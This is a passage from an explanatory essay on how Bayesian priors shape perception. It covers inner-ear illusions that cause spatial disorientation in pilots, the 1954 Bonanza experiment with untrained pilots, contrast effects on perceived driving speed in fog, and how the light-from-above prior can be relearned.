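The signal falls to 37% of its initial strength after four seconds and to 5% after twelve. When the head stops turning, the fluid keeps moving and bends the flap the other way, so the person feels a turn in the opposite direction.

The brain partly makes up for the fading by storing the signal and releasing it slowly, a process called velocity storage. This prolongs the reflex eye movements that the canals drive, which decay in the dark with a time constant of about 15 to 30 seconds, according to *Skull vibration induced nystagmus, velocity storage and self-stability*. At those rates, 2% to 14% of the response remains after a minute of steady turning.

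The otoliths, a pair of organs in each ear, sense linear acceleration and tilt. They behave like a pendulum hanging in a box, which swings towards the back whether the box accelerates forwards or tips backwards. Gravity and steady acceleration have the same effect on any such sensor, so better otoliths would not remove the ambiguity. *Toward a neuroergonomic understanding of spatial disorientation* identifies this as an instance of Einstein's equivalence principle.

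The canals can help resolve the ambiguity. Tilting the head is a rotation, so the brain can track tilt by adding up the rotations that the canals register. It can then attribute the part of the otolith signal that tilt doesn't explain to acceleration. But small errors in the canal signal also add up, so the estimate of tilt would drift if the brain relied on this sum alone for long.

This rarely matters on foot, because movements are short. Someone who accelerates at three tenths of the acceleration due to gravity reaches a running speed of six metres per second in about two seconds and then has to stop accelerating. Laurens and Angelaki conclude that the system works best for movements lasting less than about three seconds. Vision corrects the errors that build up over longer ones. An aircraft can turn for minutes or accelerate for half a minute, and a pilot in cloud has no outside view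 to correct the errors.

### The leans, the spiral and the false climb

In a well-flown turn, the aircraft banks so that the combined force of gravity and acceleration presses the pilot straight down into the seat, as in level flight. The otoliths therefore indicate that the pilot is upright, even though the force is stronger than usual. In a level turn, it is stronger by a factor of 1 ÷ cos(bank angle), which is 1.15 at a bank of 30° and 2 at 60°.

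To measure how much of a bank people feel, researchers flew them in five-minute turns banked at about 45° and had them set a luminous line to horizontal in the dark. On average, people felt 37% of the tilt (about 17°) at the start of the turn and 17% (about 8°) at the end. Individuals differed widely.

The leans begin with a bank that the pilot does not feel, either because it has lasted a long time or because the aircraft rolled into it very slowly. Suppose the aircraft has been banked 30° to the left for a minute and feels level. The pilot checks the instruments and rolls right until the wings are level. This roll takes a couple of seconds, which is well within the range that the canals sense accurately, so the pilot feels the aircraft roll from level flight into a 30° bank to the right. The fluid in the canals had caught up with the left turn and is still moving, which adds a sense of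 turning right. The pilot may lean left to feel upright, or roll the aircraft back into the original bank.

If the pilot never notices the bank, it can develop into a graveyard spiral. Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron (1954), in *180-Degree Turn Experiment*, describe the sequence for light aircraft, many of which do not return to level flight on their own after a disturbance:

1. A gust, a slight imbalance or the pilot's own hand starts a turn.
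2. The pilot does not notice the turn, or does not correct it.
3. The bank steepens, the nose drops and the airspeed rises.
4. The pilot notices the speed and pulls back on the controls, which would raise the nose if the wings were level.
5. In a steep bank, pulling back mainly tightens the turn. The nose drops further, the speed rises again and the pilot pulls harder.

The pilot's response to the speed would have been correct in a straight dive, but it fails here because the pilot is wrong about the bank. The pilot may also steepen the bank directly, since it feels shallower as the turn goes on. *Spatial disorientation and countermeasure training for next-generation aircraft* describes pilots doing this to restore the angle they believe they had.

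Speeding up in straight flight can create a false sense of climbing. Suppose an aircraft flies level in cloud and accelerates at 0.3 g, as it might just after take-off. The pilot feels a backward push of 0.3 g from the acceleration and a downward pull of 1 g from gravity. Together they amount to 1.04 g, hardly more than usual, in a direction tilted backwards by arctan 0.3, or about 17°. Sitting still in a seat tipped back by 17° would produce a force in the same direction relative to the body. If the brain attributes all of the force to gravity, the pilot feels the nose pointing 17° above the horizon.

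A pilot who lowers the nose by 17° to correct for this puts the aircraft into a dive. At 70 metres per second, it would lose about 20 metres of height every second and reach the ground from 300 metres in less than 15 seconds. As long as thrust and drag stay about the same, the pilot still feels about 17° of climb and has a reason to lower the nose further. In the dive, gravity adds almost another 0.3 g to the acceleration along the flight path, but the otoliths cannot detect it because gravity pulls equally on the pilot and the aircraft.

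### The brain's assumptions about motion

In all three illusions, the brain favours explanations that are usually right on the ground. In the 1980s, the German physiologist Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the sense of "up" combines sensory signals with an assumption that up lies along the body's long axis. According to *Causal Inference in the Perception of Verticality*, later researchers reinterpreted this assumption as a prior in Bayes' rule. A second prior is that the body is probably not accelerating much.

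A simplified calculation shows how the two priors divide up an ambiguous signal. For small angles, the otolith signal f is roughly the sum of the tilt, in radians, and the acceleration, in units of g. Suppose that the brain expects both to be near zero, with standard deviations σₜ for tilt and σₐ for acceleration, and ignore noise in the otoliths. The most probable tilt is then

estimated tilt = f × σₜ² ÷ (σₜ² + σₐ²)

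This is the same inverse-variance weighting as for the picker's fruit, applied to two competing expectations about one signal. People on foot tilt often but seldom accelerate for long, so σₜ might be 0.3 and σₐ 0.1. The brain then attributes 90% of the signal to tilt. With f at 0.3, the pilot feels about 15° of climb and only 0.03 g of acceleration, although the true values are 0° and 0.3 g.

Laurens and Angelaki apply the same idea to signals that change over time. Their model has priors for zero rotation and zero linear acceleration. When the canal signal becomes uncertain, the first prior pulls the estimate of rotation towards zero, so a long turn seems to slow down and stop. The second pulls the estimate of "down" towards the direction of the total force, so a long acceleration gradually feels like a tilt. Both priors limit the build-up of noise during ordinary movement but cause errors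 in movements that used to be rare. A longer memory for rotation would reduce the illusion of having stopped turning but would also let more noise accumulate.

Flying in cloud is mainly a base-rate shift. A tilt of 17° and an acceleration of 0.3 g each move the otoliths exactly as they do on the ground, whereas the lamp changed where the brightest region lay. But long accelerations and turns are much more common in an aircraft than on foot, and the brain still expects them to be rare.

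Experiments support several parts of this account. People on a moving platform with a screen attached judged their tilt and acceleration while experimenters independently varied what they saw and what they felt. What people saw changed how they interpreted the force on their bodies. The less variable signal had more influence, and people judged more precisely with both signals than with one. *The role of vision in sensory integration models for predicting motion perception* cites a study by Tokumaru and colleagues in which a visible horizon weakened the false sense of tilt. A Bayesian model predicts this, because the horizon provides independent evidence about tilt.

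The illusion on its own is weaker evidence, since a simpler theory also predicts it. *The otolith vermis* describes this theory, called frequency segregation, in which the brain treats slow changes in the otolith signal as tilt and fast ones as movement, without using the canals to tell them apart. *Learning capabilities to resolve tilt-translation ambiguity in goldfish* reports that people moving back and forth in the dark feel tilt when they do so less than once every 20 seconds, and movement when they do so more than four times a second. If a tilt and a movement produce the same otolith signal, frequency segregation predicts that they feel identical, but they should feel different if the brain uses the canals. Laurens and Angelaki hold that the brain does use the canals, and that filtering by frequency only keeps its estimate of tilt from drifting.

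Another difficulty arises when people who are tilted sideways in the dark try to set a line to vertical. At tilts above 45° they set it too close to the direction of their own body, as a prior for being upright predicts. At smaller tilts they err in the opposite direction, which researchers long considered incompatible with Bayesian inference. *Explaining attractive and repulsive biases in the subjective visual vertical* (Glasauer and Medendorp, 2026) derives both errors from a single Bayesian model by assuming that sensory noise varies with the angle of tilt. The variability of people's settings does change with tilt, which fits this assumption, but the model infers the sensory noise from that variability rather than from a separate measurement.

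*Coding of Velocity Storage in the Vestibular Nuclei* raises the more general reservation that such models describe overall behaviour and perception whether or not their filters are called Bayesian. Laurens and Angelaki note that, for rotation about a vertical axis, their model is mathematically equivalent to a 1977 model that has no priors. Measurements of such rotations therefore cannot show that the brain represents probabilities. The Bayesian model does offer a reason why the signal should fade, which the older model left as a setting to fit to the data.

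### Twenty pilots in a Bonanza

The best-known experiment on pilots without instrument training began when the foundation of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, an American group, asked the University of Illinois for a simple way to get such pilots out of cloud alive. Bryan and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers aged 19 to 60 with no experience of flying by instruments. They chose a Beechcraft Bonanza, a fast single-engined aeroplane, because their technique for escaping cloud was hardest to carry out in it. None of the volunteers had flown a Bonanza solo, and the researchers loaded it with its centre of gravity as far back as the rules allowed.

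Amber window panels and blue goggles blocked the pilot's view outside but left the instruments visible. The researchers covered the artificial horizon, gyroscopic direction indicator and rate-of-climb indicator, but left the airspeed indicator, altimeter, compass and turn indicator uncovered. Each pilot then tried to fly straight and level. The instructor ended the attempt when the aircraft reached a dangerous condition, such as a stall, a bank of more than 45° or a speed above normal fast cruise.

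All 20 pilots lost control. Nineteen entered a graveyard spiral and one pulled the nose up almost to a stall. The time from putting on the goggles to the instructor's order to remove them averaged 178 seconds (178.8 by the times in the original table). Timing ended when the instructor stepped in, and in the spirals he took over at 185 miles an hour, before the aircraft reached its speed limit of 202. The study therefore did not measure how long an untrained pilot has to live after entering cloud, although people often quote the number that way.

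The times also varied widely around the average. Seven pilots lost control within 65 seconds, two of them in 20 seconds, while four lasted six minutes or longer. Some features of the test probably shortened these times, including the unfamiliar aircraft, its loading and the missing artificial horizon. The syllabus also required the instructor to tell pilots beforehand that a normal attempt would be "dramatically unsuccessful", which may have discouraged them. On the other hand, the pilots were not caught by surprise and faced no real weather.

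The pilots next had four lessons in getting out of cloud, and two of them had a fifth. They learned to take their hands off the control wheel and keep the turn needle centred with the rudder pedals while they lowered the landing gear, reduced power, and set the trim and throttle to marks made in advance. Once the aircraft had settled, they turned it round with the rudder and flew back the way they had come. Each pilot then made three test flights, and 59 of the 60 succeeded. On the other flight, the pilot forgot to reset the power and kept descending until the instructor pointed this out about 100 feet above the ground.

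By then the pilots had spent an average of only two hours flying without an outside view, including the tests. Their inner ears had probably not changed much, and they had the same instruments as on the first flight, but they had learned which ones to act on. However, the technique also slowed the aircraft and relied partly on its natural stability, and the study had no group that learned only to watch the needle. It therefore shows that the whole procedure worked soon after training, but not how much each part contributed or how long the skill lasted.

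### How often disorientation kills

The latest official analysis of American accidents covers general aviation, which is civil flying other than scheduled airlines and similar commercial services. *Spatial Disorientation in Fatal General Aviation Accidents* (Baumgartner, Sigmon and colleagues, 2025) uses federal accident reports to identify 367 fatal accidents involving spatial disorientation in fixed-wing aircraft from 2003 to 2021. They killed 741 people, including 11 on the ground. These accidents made up 7.4% of all fatal general aviation accidents, compared with 15.6% in 1970–75 and 13.2% in 1976–92. But the share rose somewhat between 2003 and 2021, reaching 12.8% in 2021, when there were 27 such accidents.

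In 161 of the 367 accidents (44%), the pilot had intended to fly by sight but entered conditions that required instruments. Of these pilots, 127 had no instrument rating. Many of the pilots who flew into such weather had known about it before the flight, so sudden changes in the weather do not fully explain the accidents.

Among accidents that investigators linked to disorientation, 94% were fatal, compared with 19% of general aviation accidents overall. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that investigators may name disorientation more readily when the pilot has died and cannot give another account, which could explain part of the gap. The figures exclude pilots who become disorientated but recover, so 94% is not a disorientated pilot's risk of dying.

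### Why pilots need a different cue

A pilot who understands inner-ear illusions still feels the false tilt, and so cannot correct for it in the way the fruit picker could correct for a known base-rate shift. *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* explains that illusions occur on every flight, whether or not the pilot notices them, and that a pilot can be aware of an illusion without being disorientated. Training can therefore change how pilots respond to an illusion without removing it.

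Correcting the felt cue deliberately would not work well either, because the inner ear's error is not constant. It depends on how long the aircraft has been turning, how fast it rolled and how hard it is accelerating, which the pilot does not know in cloud. A pilot can feel level in both level flight and a long, steady bank, and cannot tell them apart by feel. Even a prior fitted to flying would not solve this. If σₐ in the earlier calculation rises to 0.3 to match σₜ, the brain attributes half of the signal to tilt, and the pilot in level flight still feels about 9° of climb. Practice has a similar limit, because it can recalibrate a cue only if the error is consistent enough to learn.

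An artificial horizon uses a gyroscope or similar sensors to show the aircraft's pitch and bank independently of the pilot's sense of balance. The pilot has to follow the instrument rather than average its reading with what the body feels. If the horizon shows level flight and the body feels a 17° climb, averaging the two still leads the pilot to lower the nose by more than 8°.

Even professional pilots find it hard to rely on the artificial horizon instead of what they feel, because what they feel can affect how they read it. In *Leans Illusion in Hexapod Simulator Facilitates Erroneous Responses to Artificial Horizon* (van den Hoed, Landman and colleagues, 2020), 18 airline pilots in a moving simulator had to roll to wings level using only the artificial horizon. Before it appeared, they usually felt a roll in the direction of the bank it was about to show, but in some runs they felt a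 roll in the opposite direction. This false cue made them more likely to respond wrongly to the instrument.

Instruments are also cues that pilots must learn to interpret. Bryan and colleagues describe untrained pilots who fix their attention on the airspeed indicator or altimeter, which they know from ordinary flying. These readings lag behind the aircraft's movements, so a pilot who chases them can correct for a dive that has already ended and enter a series of increasingly steep climbs and dives. The turn needle had the advantage of directly showing the aircraft's turning, which the pilots most needed to control and could not feel.

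Disorientation accounts for a smaller share of fatal accidents in American general aviation than it did in the 1970s, and Baumgartner and colleagues think that education probably helped. But *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports that military accident rates have not fallen over four decades, even though training about disorientation is widespread. Neither trend isolates the effect of training, because aircraft and the way people fly them have also changed. Pilots in the Illinois experiment found taking their hands off the wheel the hardest step psychologically. After passing their tests, two of them tried keeping their hands on to smooth out the aircraft's pitching, but their mistimed corrections made it worse, and both soon let go again.

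## Judging speed in fog

A driver in fog can usually still see some of the road, but with less contrast (the difference in brightness between an object and its background) than on a clear day. Fog is rare and figures in only one to three per cent of fatal road crashes, according to Saffarian, Happee and de Winter (2012), in *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* But crashes in fog tend to be more severe, and some are pile-ups that kill several people. Sound laboratory results show that low contrast makes motion look slower. For years, researchers thought this explained part of the danger, because drivers in fog would speed up without noticing, but that explanation is probably wrong.

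### Why faint patterns look slower

Stone and Thompson (1992), in *Effect of Contrast on Human Speed Perception*, showed six people two patterns of drifting stripes, one above the other, for half a second and asked which moved faster. Stripes with 70% contrast had to move about a third slower to look as fast as stripes with 10% contrast. Five of the six people consistently saw the fainter stripes as slower. The effect was weaker when the patterns appeared one after the other. Blakemore and Snowden (1999), in *The effect of contrast upon perceived speed*, mention that some other experimenters failed to find the effect. Stone and Thompson concluded that fog might cause significant errors in judging speed.

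Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, derive the effect from two assumptions. The brain's measurements of motion are noisy, and slow motions are more common than fast ones. The second assumption amounts to a prior for slow motion, which they model as a bell curve centred on zero. With an expected value of zero, the usual weighting of a cue against an expectation reduces to

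estimated speed = measured speed × σₚ² ÷ (σₚ² + σₘ²)

where σₚ is the standard deviation of the prior and σₘ that of the measurement. Suppose, for illustration, that σₚ is 200 km/h and that a driver's eyes measure a speed of 100 km/h. If σₘ is 40 km/h, the estimate is about 96 km/h. If low contrast doubles σₘ to 80 km/h, the estimate falls to about 86. A driver who wants the road to look as fast as it did at 100 km/h on a clear day would then have to drive at about 112.

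The prior reduces the average error of someone who mostly sees slow motion. On a motorway, fast motion is common, so the same prior causes errors that are nearly all in one direction. This is a base-rate shift, like the one that affects a pilot in cloud.

Weiss and colleagues support the prior for slow motion by showing that it also predicts other illusions. In one, a thin, slanting rhombus moves horizontally. People see this correctly at high contrast, but at low contrast the rhombus seems to move diagonally. A viewer can only measure how fast a straight edge moves at right angles to itself, so the long edges alone fit many velocities, the slowest of which is diagonal. The corners reveal the true direction, but at low contrast they are weaker evidence and the prior outweighs them. The model also correctly predicts that a fat rhombus seems to move horizontally at either contrast. The model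 has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the width of the prior, and changing it a hundredfold does not change this pattern.

Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence for the prior. Stocker and Simoncelli (2006), in *Noise characteristics and prior expectations in human visual speed perception*, later inferred the prior and noise that best explained people's judgements, and obtained a close fit. This shows which speeds people act as if they expect, but not how common different speeds are in the world. The 2002 model also applies only where the whole image shares a single motion, so it cannot handle the expanding image a driver sees when looking down the road.

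### Two kinds of simulated fog

In 1998, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle used driving scenes to test how fog affects judgments of speed. Saffarian and colleagues report that people in the study judged the scenes to move more slowly as the simulated fog became denser, and that they drove faster in a simple driving simulator. Sudkamp and Souto (2023) describe tests of this kind, in which people accelerate to a set speed without a speedometer.

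However, the commentary *Motion Perception* points out that the simulation reduced the contrast of everything in the scene equally. That is roughly what a driver sees through a misted windscreen. In fog, contrast falls with distance because more water droplets lie in front of a distant object than in front of a near one.

In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) compared simulated fog, which reduces contrast more at greater distances, with a uniform reduction in contrast. The share of contrast that remained at a distance of d metres was e^(−0.1d) in moderate fog and e^(−0.3d) in dense fog. In moderate fog, a patch of road kept 74% of its contrast at 3 metres, 37% at 10 metres and 5% at 30 metres. For the uniform reduction, the researchers put a transparent grey layer in front of the whole scene. They matched each layer to one of the fogs so that the scene's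 overall contrast was the same. The moderate layer left 72% of the contrast at every distance.

Twelve experienced drivers sat in front of a curved screen that filled nearly their entire field of view. They watched pairs of 0.7-second scenes and judged which scene in each pair moved faster. One scene was clear and moved at 40, 60 or 90 km/h, while a computer varied the speed of the other to find where the two looked equally fast. Another ten drivers practised holding the same three speeds in clear conditions. They then drove without a speedometer and pressed a button when they thought they had reached the target speed.

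| View | Overall contrast | Speed that looked as fast as the clear scene (km/h) | Speed driven (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.46 | 65.0 | 85.1 |
| Moderate fog | 0.31 | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| Dense fog | 0.19 | 41.7 | 70.9 |
| Moderate uniform loss | 0.31 | 95.5 | 93.6 |
| Severe uniform loss | 0.19 | 95.2 | 101.3 |

With uniform contrast loss, a scene had to move at about 95 km/h to look as fast as the clear one, so people underestimated its speed, as in the earlier studies. In dense fog, a scene moving at only 42 km/h looked as fast as the clear one, so people overestimated its speed. Both figures are averages over the three set speeds. In line with these misjudgments, drivers went 17% slower in dense fog than in clear conditions and 19% faster with severe uniform contrast loss.

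They also drove too fast in clear conditions, averaging 85 km/h when the set speeds averaged 63 km/h. Their speeds in dense fog were therefore the closest to the set speeds. The experiment is better evidence of the difference between the conditions than of how accurately people judge speed in fog.

### Why the near road matters

Pretto and colleagues tested whether the distribution of contrast was responsible by inventing an "anti-fog" that hid the near road and left the distance clear. Its overall contrast matched that of an ordinary simulated fog. Ten more drivers judged a clear scene moving at 60 km/h to be as fast as a foggy scene moving at 48 km/h and an anti-fog scene moving at 122 km/h. When the same people drove, they averaged 68 km/h in clear conditions, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog.

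Geometry may explain why the near road has this influence. Suppose a car travels at 90 km/h and the driver's eyes are 1.2 metres above the road. A mark on the road 50 metres ahead moves through the driver's view at about 0.7° per second, while a mark 5 metres ahead moves at about 65° per second. In the moderate fog, the near mark keeps 61% of its contrast and the distant one less than 1%. If the brain relies most on what it sees clearly, fog makes it rely more on the parts of the scene that move fastest across the eye.

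Pretto and colleagues explain the result in terms of the visual field. A driver looking straight ahead sees the near road in peripheral vision. In an earlier study, the researchers had found that people overestimate speed when something covers the centre of their view and underestimate it when something covers the periphery. Their fog experiments cannot separate the effect of position in the visual field from that of speed across the eye, because the near road was both peripheral and fast.

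Later researchers have largely accepted that the distribution of contrast determines the direction of the error. *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm* treats this as well established, citing studies that used several methods. Sudkamp and Souto start from it in *The effect of contrast on pedestrians’ perception of vehicle speed*, which extends the question from how people judge their own speed to how they judge a passing car's.

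### Problems for the slow-motion prior

A prior centred on zero can only lower an estimate, and it lowers it more as the measurement becomes less precise. It therefore cannot explain why a scene looks faster in fog than in clear air. It might still explain the results for uniform loss, but with the illustrative prior of 200 km/h, the measurement's standard deviation would have to rise from 40 to about 145 km/h for a scene at 95 km/h to look as fast as a clear one at 65 km/h. The smallest difference in speed that Pretto's participants could detect rose by only about 40%, and Stone and Thompson found no systematic loss of precision with fainter stripes. A narrower prior would need less extra noise, so these findings count against these particular numbers more than against the general idea.

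Fast patterns pose a more direct challenge. In 1982, Peter Thompson reported that lowering the contrast of moving stripes made them look slower, but made them look faster when more than eight stripes a second passed a given spot. He and Stone later failed to get reliable data at such speeds with a stricter method, and Weiss and colleagues cited this failure in dismissing the finding as a probable artefact. But Thompson, Brooks and Hammett (2005), in *Speed can go up as well as down at low contrast*, confirmed that fast patterns can look faster than they are when contrast is low, so that dismissal no longer holds.

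Dim light causes a similar problem. Pritchard and Hammett, in *The effect of luminance on simulated driving speed*, cite a 2007 study by Hammett and colleagues in which patterns looked faster in dim light than in bright light. If the prior were the whole explanation, dim light should make motion look slower, because the measurement would be less precise. Pritchard and Hammett then had five people drive in a simulator through filters that let through less than 1% of the light. Depending on the spacing of the road markings, the drivers were 12% or 22% too slow at a target of 30 mph, and 18% or 29% too slow at 70 mph.

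Thompson and colleagues prefer a model in which the brain estimates speed from the ratio of responses in two groups of nerve cells, one tuned to slow motion and one to fast. If a change in the image weakens one group's response more than the other's, perceived speed can rise or fall. Defenders of the prior can answer that contrast also alters the measurement, before any expectation is applied. An extension of the 2002 model already allows for how each person perceives contrast, and it fits the data on slow stripes better, but it does not explain why the effect reverses for fast ones. Neither kind of model covers a scene whose contrast varies from place to place. Pritchard and Hammett conclude that there is still no clear account of how the visual system encodes speed.

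### The experiment as an unfamiliar environment

Even uniform loss of contrast does not seem to make people speed up on a real road. In *Effects of reduced contrast on the perception and control of speed* (Carberry, Wood and Owens, 2010), 14 people drove a car round a 2.85 km closed circuit without seeing the speedometer, both with and without diffusing filters on the windscreen and side windows. When told to drive at set speeds between 25 and 70 km/h, they drove more slowly with the filters. Pretto and colleagues list this study among those in which low contrast made people underestimate their speed, but underestimating their speed should have made the drivers go faster.

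Carberry and colleagues infer that the drivers felt they were going faster than they were. Caution could also explain the result, since the filters had little or no effect on the speeds drivers reported aloud. *Simulation of driving in low-visibility conditions* (2015) examined whether depth perception from two eyes could explain the difference between the road and the laboratory. People compared filmed drives at high and low contrast, and the low-contrast drives looked slower by the same amount in 3-D as in 2-D. The difference is therefore more likely to come from the wider view in a real car or from cues other than sight.

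Participants in the laboratory experiments did misjudge speed, but in conditions that were unfamiliar to them. On a foggy road, contrast falls with distance, whereas a uniform grey layer reduces it equally at all distances. Pretto and colleagues point out that drivers rarely encounter uniform contrast loss, because they clear a misted windscreen before setting off, and never encounter anti-fog, in which contrast is lowest nearby. Participants were worse at telling speeds apart under uniform loss and anti-fog, but did as well in simulated fog as in clear conditions. An error that appears under a uniform layer will therefore not necessarily appear in fog, even if both reduce overall contrast by the same amount.

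Brunswik's representative design guards against this kind of mistake, because an experimenter who samples real situations also preserves the relations between their cues. Changing contrast alone makes its effect easier to identify but can produce combinations of cues that drivers never see. The wartime test of flyers' depth perception failed in a similar way.

Pretto's fog was more realistic, but reviewers for the journal eLife pointed out that the simulated road had few landmarks and no traffic, bends or hills. Pretto and colleagues replied that they had left out landmarks on purpose, because drivers could have used them to work out their speed by reasoning. Drivers on real roads can do that. If people can substitute one cue for another, an experiment that removes the alternatives may exaggerate the influence of the cue that remains.

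The simulated fogs were also extremely dense. Visibility, defined as the distance at which a white object keeps only 5% of its contrast, was 30 metres in the moderate fog and 10 metres in the dense one. *Some aspects of motorway traffic behaviour in fog* (1980) studied traffic on the British M4 motorway in daylight fogs with visibility down to 150 metres. By the same formula, an object in a fog with 150 metres' visibility keeps 90% of its contrast at 5 metres and 37% at 50 metres. The distant road is much easier to see than in the simulated fogs, so drivers might overestimate speed less.

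Observing real traffic avoids the problem of unrepresentative fog, but it does not show what drivers perceive. Saffarian and colleagues cite motorway measurements in which about 30% of vehicles followed within two seconds of the one in front when visibility was 150 metres, about 2.5 times the share in clear weather. Drivers might follow closely because they misjudge speed or distance, or because they want to keep the car ahead in sight. In Saffarian's own simulator study, 27 people reported feeling more at risk in fog when they could not see the car ahead. Drivers would then have a reason to follow too closely even if fog makes them overestimate their speed.

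## The assumption that light comes from above, and how it is relearned

Shading shows that a surface is curved, but not whether it curves outwards or inwards. A bump lit from above is bright at the top and dark at the bottom, and so is a dent lit from below. When nothing else reveals where the light is, the two look identical. People usually see a shape that is bright at the top as a bump, and if they turn the picture upside down, they see a dent. They judge as if the light came from overhead or, according to *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* (Colombo, 2017), from above and to the left. Psychologists call this assumption the light-from-above prior. Flying insects also rely on the fact that light usually comes from above, but they use it to tell which way is up.

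Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, treat the inference as an application of Bayes' rule. Let θ be the direction of the shape's bright edge, measured from the top of the picture, and suppose that bumps and dents are equally common. If the shape is a bump, the light must come from θ, and if it is a dent, the light must come from the opposite side. Everything then depends on where the viewer expects the light to be:

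P(bump | bright edge at θ) = p(light from θ) ÷ [p(light from θ) + p(light from θ + 180°)]

Suppose a viewer considers light from directly above 20 times as probable as light from directly below, with a smooth curve in between. A shape that is bright at the top is a bump with probability 0.95. If the bright edge is 60° from the top, the probability is 0.82, and if it is at the side, 0.5. Now suppose the light in a new place is centred 30° to the right of overhead. The probability of a bump rises from 0.5 to 0.82 for a shape that is bright on its right side, but falls only from 0.95 to 0.93 for a shape that is bright at the top. The old assumption therefore fails mainly on shapes that are bright at the side, whereas light from below would mislead the viewer about nearly every shape. This is a cue-cause shift, because bumps are as common as before but bright in a different place.

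The assumption has little chance to cause errors in ordinary scenes. Colombo describes an experiment by Morgenstern and colleagues in which people judged shapes from shading while other evidence about the light varied in strength. Even barely perceptible evidence, such as a faint shadow, overrode the assumption.

### Is the assumption inherited?

In 1970 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger reported an experiment with chickens reared in cages lit from below. If chickens learn from experience where light comes from, these birds should have interpreted shading as though light came from below. They still behaved as though it came from above, and according to *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013), they interpreted shadows and depth no differently from control birds. Hershberger concluded that the assumption is probably innate.

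In people, the assumption that light comes from above seems to change with age. Colombo cites a study by Thomas and colleagues in which children aged 4 to 12 judged a shaded ring. Younger children relied more on an expectation that objects bulge outwards, and the assumption of overhead light gained influence only later. One explanation is that children judge shading relative to their own bodies until about age seven, and light has no consistent direction relative to the body before a child can walk, since a baby lying on its back has the ceiling lamp in front of its face.

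*Gravity-dependent change in the ‘light-from-above’ prior* (Barnett-Cowan, Ernst and Bülthoff, 2018) reports that, even in adults, the assumed direction of light depends on the body's orientation to gravity, not only on which way is up in the image on the retina. The experiment used a robot arm to tilt seven men into different positions.

Colombo points out that "innate" can mean either that a trait develops in much the same way whatever the environment, or that no theory of learning can explain its origin. Hershberger's results with chickens are evidence that the assumption that light comes from above is innate in the first sense in that species. They do not show that it is fixed in people, who might inherit a starting value and then adjust it.

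### Changing the assumption by touch

In *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (2004), Adams, Graf and Ernst tested whether adults can adjust their assumption that light comes from above. They showed people shaded discs, viewed with one eye, and inferred from their answers where each person assumed the light was. During training, the participants could also touch the discs. The shapes they felt were consistent with a light 30° to one side of the direction they had assumed, so some discs that looked like bumps felt like dents. When the participants later judged the discs by sight alone, the direction they assumed had moved towards the trained one. Their conference summary, *Re-learning the light source prior* (2004), describes the new direction as "slightly shifted".

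Before and after training, the participants also judged which of two sides of an object was lighter, a task they did not practise during training. This judgement depends on where they assume the light comes from, because a surface that faces the light has to be darker than it looks. Training changed these judgements too, which suggests that the participants had learned something about the light rather than merely learning to answer "bump" to certain pictures.

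However, training did not change the assumption in every task. Champion and Adams (2007), in *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, trained people in a similar way and then had them search for the one disc that was upside down relative to the rest. People normally find it more easily when the shading runs vertically than when it runs horizontally, which researchers have taken as a sign that people assume light comes from above. Training changed the light direction people assumed when they judged shapes, but not the direction that affected their search. It did weaken another expectation's effect on search, the expectation that objects are convex, so the search task could show effects of training.

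These results are hard to explain if the brain uses a single stored light direction for every purpose. Judgments of lightness and shape may not share one either. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* discusses an illusion in which a picture of a surface looks slightly darker one way up than the other, because the visual system allows for stronger light from above. The title indicates that this use of the prior is separate from its use in judging shape. If so, the 2004 training must have affected both processes for its effect to transfer.

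*Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local* raises a broader doubt about whether touch revises visual assumptions. In that study, touching a surface strongly changed how steeply it appeared to slant, but only temporarily and only near the point of contact. The proposed explanation is that people gave weight to what they felt while they were feeling it, without revising any assumption. This cannot fully explain the change in the light prior, because that effect lasted for days after the touching ended.

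The evidence for this comes from the 2010 experiment, in which fourteen people who had trained on two days returned for further tests during the following week. The effect was still there in nearly all of them. They had spent the intervening days under light that presumably came mostly from overhead. If they had a single prior that was constantly updated, that light should have pulled it back towards its old value. Adams and colleagues infer that the participants had kept a separate assumption for the laboratory. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since slow forgetting could produce the same result. A direct test would measure where the same people assume light comes from when they are outside the laboratory.

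Seriès and Seitz contrast human adults, who can update the prior, with chickens, which apparently cannot. But this contrast may be due as much to differences in training as to species. Hershberger changed the lighting in which the birds grew up, while the human participants repeatedly misjudged a shape and then felt the correct one.

### Prism goggles on people and chicks

Prisms allow a closer comparison because researchers have fitted them to both species. A wedge-shaped prism in front of the eye shifts the view sideways. People wearing one initially reach to one side of an object, but after some attempts they reach correctly. When they take the prism off, they miss on the opposite side. This aftereffect shows that they have recalibrated how they reach for what they see, because someone who had only been deliberately adjusting their aim could stop when the prism came off.

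*Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* describes a typical test. Participants pointed at a target through a prism that displaced it by 11.3°. A cover hid the hand during the movement, so they saw their error only when the fingertip appeared at the end. They also pointed without the prism before and after, with no view of the finger. The study compared 20 people who had surgery for cataracts present from birth with two groups of 20 sighted people, one of which saw a blurred target. The blur matched the poor sight that remains after surgery, so the researchers could separate its effect from a difference in learning. According to the title, people who gain their sight this way need years before they recalibrate normally, so they evidently have to learn how to use the errors they see.

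In 1956, Eckhard Hess reported an experiment in which he fitted newly hatched chicks with hoods containing prisms. According to Scientific American's *Space Perception in the Chick*, he wanted to find out whether chicks learn to locate objects, are born able to, or develop the ability as they mature. The chicks pecked where the food appeared to be and kept missing it to one side. A photograph at Google Arts & Culture shows one pecking at the air beside a map pin.

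Later results do not support a conclusion as strong as the title of ACSH's *Chickens Never Learn*, a popular retelling of the experiment. In *Primacy of the negative aftereffect over positive adaptation in prism adaptation*, Rossi (1969) had chicks wear 8.5° prisms from the day they hatched. On the fourth day he found no sign of learning. On the sixth, the chicks still missed by about as much as before, but when he replaced the prisms with flat plates, they missed in the opposite direction. By the sixteenth day, this aftereffect was larger than the adaptation that theory predicted.

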